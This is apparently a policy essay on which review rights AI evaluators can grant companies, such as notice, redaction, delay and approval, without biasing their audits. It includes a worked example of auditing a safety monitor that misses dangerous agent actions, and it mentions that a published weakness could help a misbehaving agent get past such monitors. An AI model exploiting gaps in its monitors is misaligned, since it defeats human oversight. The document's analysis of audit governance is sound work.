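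Byrne has asked Anthropic to send the committee a confidential copy of the evidence by December 11, but politicians may not be the best people to interpret it either. Anthropic already works with Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff could probably judge whether METR had read the data correctly and whether each cut protected something confidential. They could then publish a short opinion without releasing the evidence.

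## Which review rights can an AI evaluator grant without biasing its findings?

An evaluator can give the company notice, a chance to comment on facts, a narrow right to redact and a short delay with little risk of bias. It should refuse the company any right to withdraw from the audit silently and, in nearly all cases, a right to approve the report. The company can own the test records if the evaluator keeps a copy and the right to use it.

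Nobody has compared AI audits that differ only in these clauses. Some of the support comes from AI evaluations, and the rest is inference from medicine and other professions.

| Right | Grant it? | Limits | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | About a week | AI evaluations and credit ratings; a warning from one drug trial |
| Factual comment | Yes | In writing, with evidence; the evaluator decides | AI evaluations and government audits |
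| Redaction right | Yes, for listed kinds of secret | Test results never count as confidential; the evaluator marks every cut | AI evaluations; inference from medicine |
| Delay right | Yes | One delay, ending on a fixed date | Computer security; inference from medicine |
| Approval right | No, with rare exceptions | Readers must know about it | Mostly inference from medicine |
| Ownership of the data | Yes | The evaluator can keep, use and publish its results | Inference from medicine |
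| Silent exit | No, once access begins | The company may leave publicly and explain why | Economic theory and credit ratings; inference from medicine |

### Notice and factual comment

A week's notice gives the company time to look for accidental disclosures and prepare a reply. METR gave four companies a week's notice before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report* and kept control of the text. Much longer notice is riskier because it gives the company time to try to block publication. In the Remune trial, Immune Response received the manuscript in July 2000 and began arbitration on September 1 to stop its publication. That is a single case from medicine, but an AI company with two months' notice could do the same.

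The best evidence for letting a company comment on factual matters comes from the Hugging Face investigation. After OpenAI read a draft that listed missing data as a limitation, it let the investigators return, and they ended up with more than four times as many records. But OpenAI's comments also led to changes in emphasis and tone. An evaluator can reduce the risk of bias by accepting comments only in writing, asking for evidence with each one, and publishing any dispute over wording instead of settling it privately.

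Company staff will still look harder for errors that hurt the company than for errors that help it. The evaluator could ask the company to confirm in writing that it has reported every error it knows of, including those in its favor. This wouldn't make staff search for favorable errors, but any who had noticed one would have to report it or sign a false statement.

### Redaction and delay

The Canadian ministry ISED advises evaluators to publish as much as they can by default, so a company that wants to remove something should have to justify it. The contract can list what the company may remove, such as training methods, customers' data and instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. It should also state that test results are never confidential.

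We expect AI companies to request too many redactions, as drug companies have. The European Medicines Agency rejected about three-quarters of the redactions that drug companies proposed on commercial grounds. However, a strict list won't always leave readers with enough evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment had a plausible justification but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator in this position should mark which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see, as METR tried to do in its updated review of an earlier Anthropic report.

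Evaluators have good reason to delay publishing some findings. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing a method of attack before the company can respond could help an attacker, or perhaps a misbehaving AI agent.

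The ENHANCE trial's sponsors held back its results for more than 20 months without using a veto, which is the best argument for giving reviews a fixed end date. Medical contracts often allow 30 to 90 days in total for review and patent filings. AI models change faster than drugs, so about 30 days seems a reasonable maximum for repairing a flaw, though nobody has measured the best length.

The evaluator could also publish in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed outside investigations that might take weeks or months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. A company would then have less to gain from delaying the full report.

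### Approval, ownership and silent exit

The approval clause in Betty Dong's contract and her university's refusal to defend her delayed her thyroid study 27 months past JAMA's planned publication date. No public case shows an AI company blocking a report in this way. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review and chose not to. The argument against approval rights in AI audits is therefore mostly an inference from medicine. But even without the medical evidence, when a company doesn't use its veto, readers can't tell whether it had no objection or the evaluator avoided saying anything it would object to.

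A company that can reject the whole report can also bargain over its wording, for example by offering to approve the report if the evaluator changes "serious" to "limited".

METR said it accepted OpenAI's approval right over its GPT-5.6 Sol report because it wanted to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is a fair reason for an early experiment, provided the evaluator tells readers about the right, as METR did.

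The right to use the data matters more than owning them. James Kahn's team could publish the Remune results because it already had most of the data when the company withheld the rest. An AI evaluator needs a similar safeguard, although companies reasonably worry about copies of sensitive records leaving their premises.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests controls that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically and reading rooms on the company's premises. These protect secrets, but an evaluator whose account has expired can't check the records when the company disputes a finding. A neutral custodian could keep a sealed copy of the records and let the evaluator consult it in a dispute.

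A company should be free to leave an audit, and it can do so silently before the evaluator has seen anything, because no finding is lost. Once access begins, the public record should show that the company took part, when it left and why. European credit rating agencies already have to disclose borrowers that sought a preliminary rating and then went elsewhere, and trial registries serve a similar purpose in medicine.

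### One draft and five requests

Suppose an evaluator tests Lantern, a safety monitor meant to flag dangerous actions by a company's AI agents. Before testing, the evaluator wrote down that it would call a miss rate above 10% "serious". In its draft, it reports that Lantern missed 31 of 200 test cases, or 15.5%, and calls this a serious weakness. The company has the rights recommended in the table and replies with five requests.

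The company asks the evaluator to **correct the total to 210** and attaches logs that show ten more cases. The evaluator compares the logs with its own records, finds that its script failed to count the ten cases, and confirms that Lantern caught all of them. It accepts the correction, and the miss rate falls to 14.8%. The evaluator has to check the outcomes as well as the total, because the rate would have risen to 16.2% if Lantern had missed three of the ten. The correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. If the test cases are a fair sample, 31 misses in 210 are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 11% to 20%.

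The company asks the evaluator to remove the name of its monitor, Lantern, saying that the name would help attackers match the report with leaked technical documents. The evaluator agrees, calls the system "Monitor A" and marks the change. If the evaluator uses the same label in later reports, readers can still see whether the monitor improves.

If the company asks the evaluator to delete the monitor's miss rate as confidential, the evaluator refuses, because the contract excludes test results from confidential information. Under the terms OpenAI published in 2025, the company could probably have argued successfully that the rate was confidential. The evaluator can still leave out descriptions of the missed cases that would show someone how to get past the monitor.

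The company asks the evaluator to change "serious" to "limited", arguing that a second monitor catches most of what Lantern misses. The evaluator didn't test the second monitor, so it keeps "serious" and prints the company's response. This decision is easier to defend because the evaluator had already written down its definition of "serious". If it had set the threshold at 15%, the ten extra cases would have moved Lantern out of the "serious" category, and it would have had to change its conclusion and explain why.

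The company asks the evaluator to delay the report until the flaw is fixed. The evaluator sent the draft on March 2 and planned to publish on March 9, but it agrees to wait for the fix or until April 1, whichever comes first. It could publish the miss rate at once and withhold only the details, but a rate this high might encourage attackers, so a short delay to the whole report is defensible. If the flaw is still there on April 1, the evaluator publishes the report without instructions for exploiting it.

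The company says on March 27 that it has fixed the flaw, and the evaluator publishes this passage:

> Monitor A missed 31 of 210 test cases (14.8%). We consider this a serious weakness because it exceeds the 10% limit we set before testing. The company considers it limited because a second monitor checks the same actions, but we did not test the second monitor. We withheld the monitor's name at the company's request, and the name does not affect our conclusions. We corrected the number of cases from 200 to 210 after the company sent us logs. We refused a request to remove the miss rate. We postponed publication from March 9 to March 27 so that the company could repair the monitor. The company says it has done so, but we have not repeated the test.

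Publishing the refused request gives the company a reason to be careful about what it asks for. It also lets readers see that the evaluator accepted a correction that helped the company and rejected a cut that would have hidden the result.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose similar rules for full audits. Companies would have input at defined points, where they could correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record, so that readers could see the objections and how the auditors dealt with them. If the two sides still disagreed, they could go to arbitration, as long as this didn't significantly delay the audit.

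The company's board and relevant executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body could take over.

Sending the full report to the board is useful even if the directors share the company's interest in good publicity, because they can't later say they weren't told about a problem. A regulator with the full text can check whether the public version leaves out something important.

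The proposal for a company-written summary is weaker. An auditor who would have emphasised something else may still agree that the summary is fair, and Anthropic's edits to METR's system card summaries have the same problem. It would be safer for the evaluator to write the summary and the company to comment on it.

Arbitration also needs limits, since Immune Response used it to try to stop publication of the Remune results. An arbitrator in an AI audit should have perhaps two weeks to decide whether a disputed passage is covered by the contract's list of secrets. The evaluator should be free to publish everything else in the meantime, so that a company can't hold up the whole report by disputing one sentence.

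### What if the company refuses the audit?

Most AI companies don't have to give evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers take part voluntarily and have substantial power over the terms. If an evaluator insists on publishing without the company's approval, the company can choose another evaluator or do without one, so a restricted report may be better for readers than no report.

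By their own account, AI companies want to keep considerable discretion over outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, supports these assessments "where appropriate" and thinks evaluators should sign confidentiality agreements and receive only the minimum information necessary. It lists independent judgement among the features of a good assessment, but says protocols for sharing findings still need to be developed. Developers can also limit an assessment by giving evaluators little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

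An invented example shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. Suppose two of ten companies have a serious problem. If evaluators refuse to grant a veto, only four companies agree to an audit, and all four are sound. Readers get four clean reports and learn little about the other six companies. If evaluators grant a veto, all ten companies agree, but the two with a problem block their reports, so readers get eight clean reports. If a public register shows that evaluators audited all ten, readers can also work out which two companies to worry about.

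In this example, granting a veto leaves readers better informed than refusing one. But if the companies can influence the wording, the two with a problem could have their reports softened, and readers would see ten reassuring reports, two of them misleading. An evaluator that has to concede something should therefore let the company veto the final text rather than edit it. The evaluator should refuse to negotiate over wording in exchange for approval, and the register should show whether the company vetoed the report.

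This compromise may not attract many companies, because one that insists on a veto might also refuse an audit that makes any use of the veto public. The example also assumes that the evaluators make no mistakes and that their need for future access doesn't affect what they write.

Accepting poor terms could also make them permanent, because a company that gets an outside endorsement on those terms has little reason to offer better ones. METR had accepted such terms before and still got better ones for its May 2026 pilot report, which no company had a right to approve. But a month later OpenAI again held an approval right over METR's work, so the better terms had not become standard.

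Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can handle most of the security risk with technical, legal and physical safeguards. If they are right, a company can't use the need to protect secrets to justify demanding control over an audit's conclusions. But the risks they list include damage to a company's reputation if its model's concerning behaviour became public. Access controls can't remove that risk from an audit meant to tell the public about such behaviour.

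### Ways to make refusal harder

Evaluators could agree on shared minimum terms, which is the aim of AEF-1, so that a company can't look for an evaluator with looser ones. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends professional associations with public lists of members, procedures for complaints and whistleblowers, and the power to remove members who break the rules. An evaluator could then tell a company that it would lose its membership if it granted an approval right. This works only if customers, insurers or governments care about membership, because otherwise a company can hire a non-member and still advertise an "independent" audit.

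Publishing the terms is easier and doesn't require every evaluator to agree. A company may be less inclined to demand a veto if the report discloses it on the first page. But many readers will see only a headline or a line in a system card, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's may need the company's permission to disclose the terms. Most articles on the trials that Kasenda and colleagues checked didn't mention a restrictive agreement, so readers can't rely on voluntary disclosure alone.

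A legal duty to accept audits would take away the company's power to refuse them. The European Union has moved partway toward such a duty with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta had not signed. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice.

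Even a mandatory audit can leave the public uninformed. New York's hiring law required employers to publish their audits, but some paid for an audit and didn't post it. A law would need to include the evaluator's right to publish, and someone would have to check for missing reports. The law might also need to protect evaluators from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who usually have far less money than AI developers, could refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of being sued over honest findings. They recommend targeted legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice.

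Pooled funding is meant to break the financial link between a company and its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

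The pollution audits in Gujarat offer some support, because central payment was part of the reform that made auditors there more honest. But plants in the reformed system couldn't turn away their assigned auditor. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would similarly need AI companies to promise to admit whichever evaluator it sent. Without that promise, a company could pay its share and still keep out an evaluator it disliked.

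Also, not every evaluator is limited mainly by money. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still depends on companies for access. A fund would probably do more for smaller evaluators that can't afford to turn down a client.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) think independence depends on more than money and publication rights. An evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its own tests, and keep doing so over time. In 12 African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed the work without controlling the computing power, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. They count a provider's computing credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator can therefore refuse a fee and still depend on a company's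 free credits, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident did.

Brundage and colleagues suggest other possible funders, including insurers, regulators and business customers. An insurer that covers a company's losses wants an accurate picture of the risk, so it is a better funder than the company itself. But it could get that picture from a confidential report and might have no interest in publishing it. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

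### What to settle before testing starts

The two sides should agree on the terms while neither knows the results. Once a company has seen a bad finding, it knows exactly which definition of "confidential" would remove it. The contract should settle at least these points:

- **Scope:** which models, periods and questions the evaluator will examine, and how it can extend the work if it discovers something unexpected.
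- **Judgements:** what words such as "serious" mean, and how the evaluator will count unclear results.
- **Review:** the dates for notice, comments and any delay, after which the evaluator may publish without further permission.
- **Redactions:** a closed list of secrets, the reasons a company must give, and the evaluator's right to describe each cut and its effect on the conclusions.
- **Records:** who holds a copy of the results, and a promise by the company not to view, keep or train on the evaluator's test material without consent.
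- **Readers of the full report:** which directors and regulators will receive it, and when.
- **Disputes:** the name of the arbitrator, a short deadline, and who pays.
- **Disclosure:** the evaluator's right to publish the terms, report a refusal of access and say that the company left.
- **Emergencies:** permission to warn the authorities at once about a serious danger.

Brundage and colleagues support several of these terms, including the promise about test material and the auditor's freedom to adjust the scope. The last term is an inference from Nancy Olivieri's case. Apotex threatened her with legal action for warning patients about a drug. An evaluator who found an AI agent attacking a hospital's computers shouldn't have to wait for a notice period to end.

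An evaluator also needs to know who will defend it in a lawsuit. Dong's university reassured her, then withdrew its support when a lawsuit seemed possible. A small nonprofit should arrange a lawyer and, if possible, insurance before it signs anything.

### When a company breaks the terms

If a company misses a deadline or withholds a promised record, the evaluator should object in writing, set a short new deadline and keep copies of the messages. Many breaches will be accidental, such as when an engineer forgets to send a file. If the company still doesn't comply, the evaluator can go to its board and then to the arbitrator. On the agreed date, the evaluator should still publish everything the dispute doesn't affect.

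When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"). They cite financial auditing standards as precedents. They also want a fair process for resolving disagreements, since a company might have a good reason to refuse, such as protecting customers' private messages.

The evaluator can often show readers how much the missing evidence matters. Suppose the company in the earlier example had withheld the records of 40 of the 210 test cases, and its monitor had missed 25 of the remaining 170. The overall miss rate would be 12% if the monitor had caught all 40, or 31% if it had missed all 40. The evaluator should publish both figures and explain that the company could have settled the question by releasing the records. If the company offered no good reason for withholding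 them, readers would be right to give more weight to the higher figure.

If the company commits a serious breach, such as pressing the evaluator to change a conclusion or trying to block publication, the evaluator has a reason to end the audit and publish a statement about what happened. The evaluator should still protect genuine secrets. If it published the company's training methods in retaliation, it could be sued, and other companies would have good reason to keep evaluators out.

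After a critical report, the company can decline to invite the evaluator back. This is the hardest form of retaliation to deal with because it doesn't breach any agreement. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. It isn't clear who could impose those sanctions while audits remain voluntary. For now, an evaluator can publish the date of each request for access and the company's answer, so that outsiders can at least see whether the invitations stopped after a critical report.
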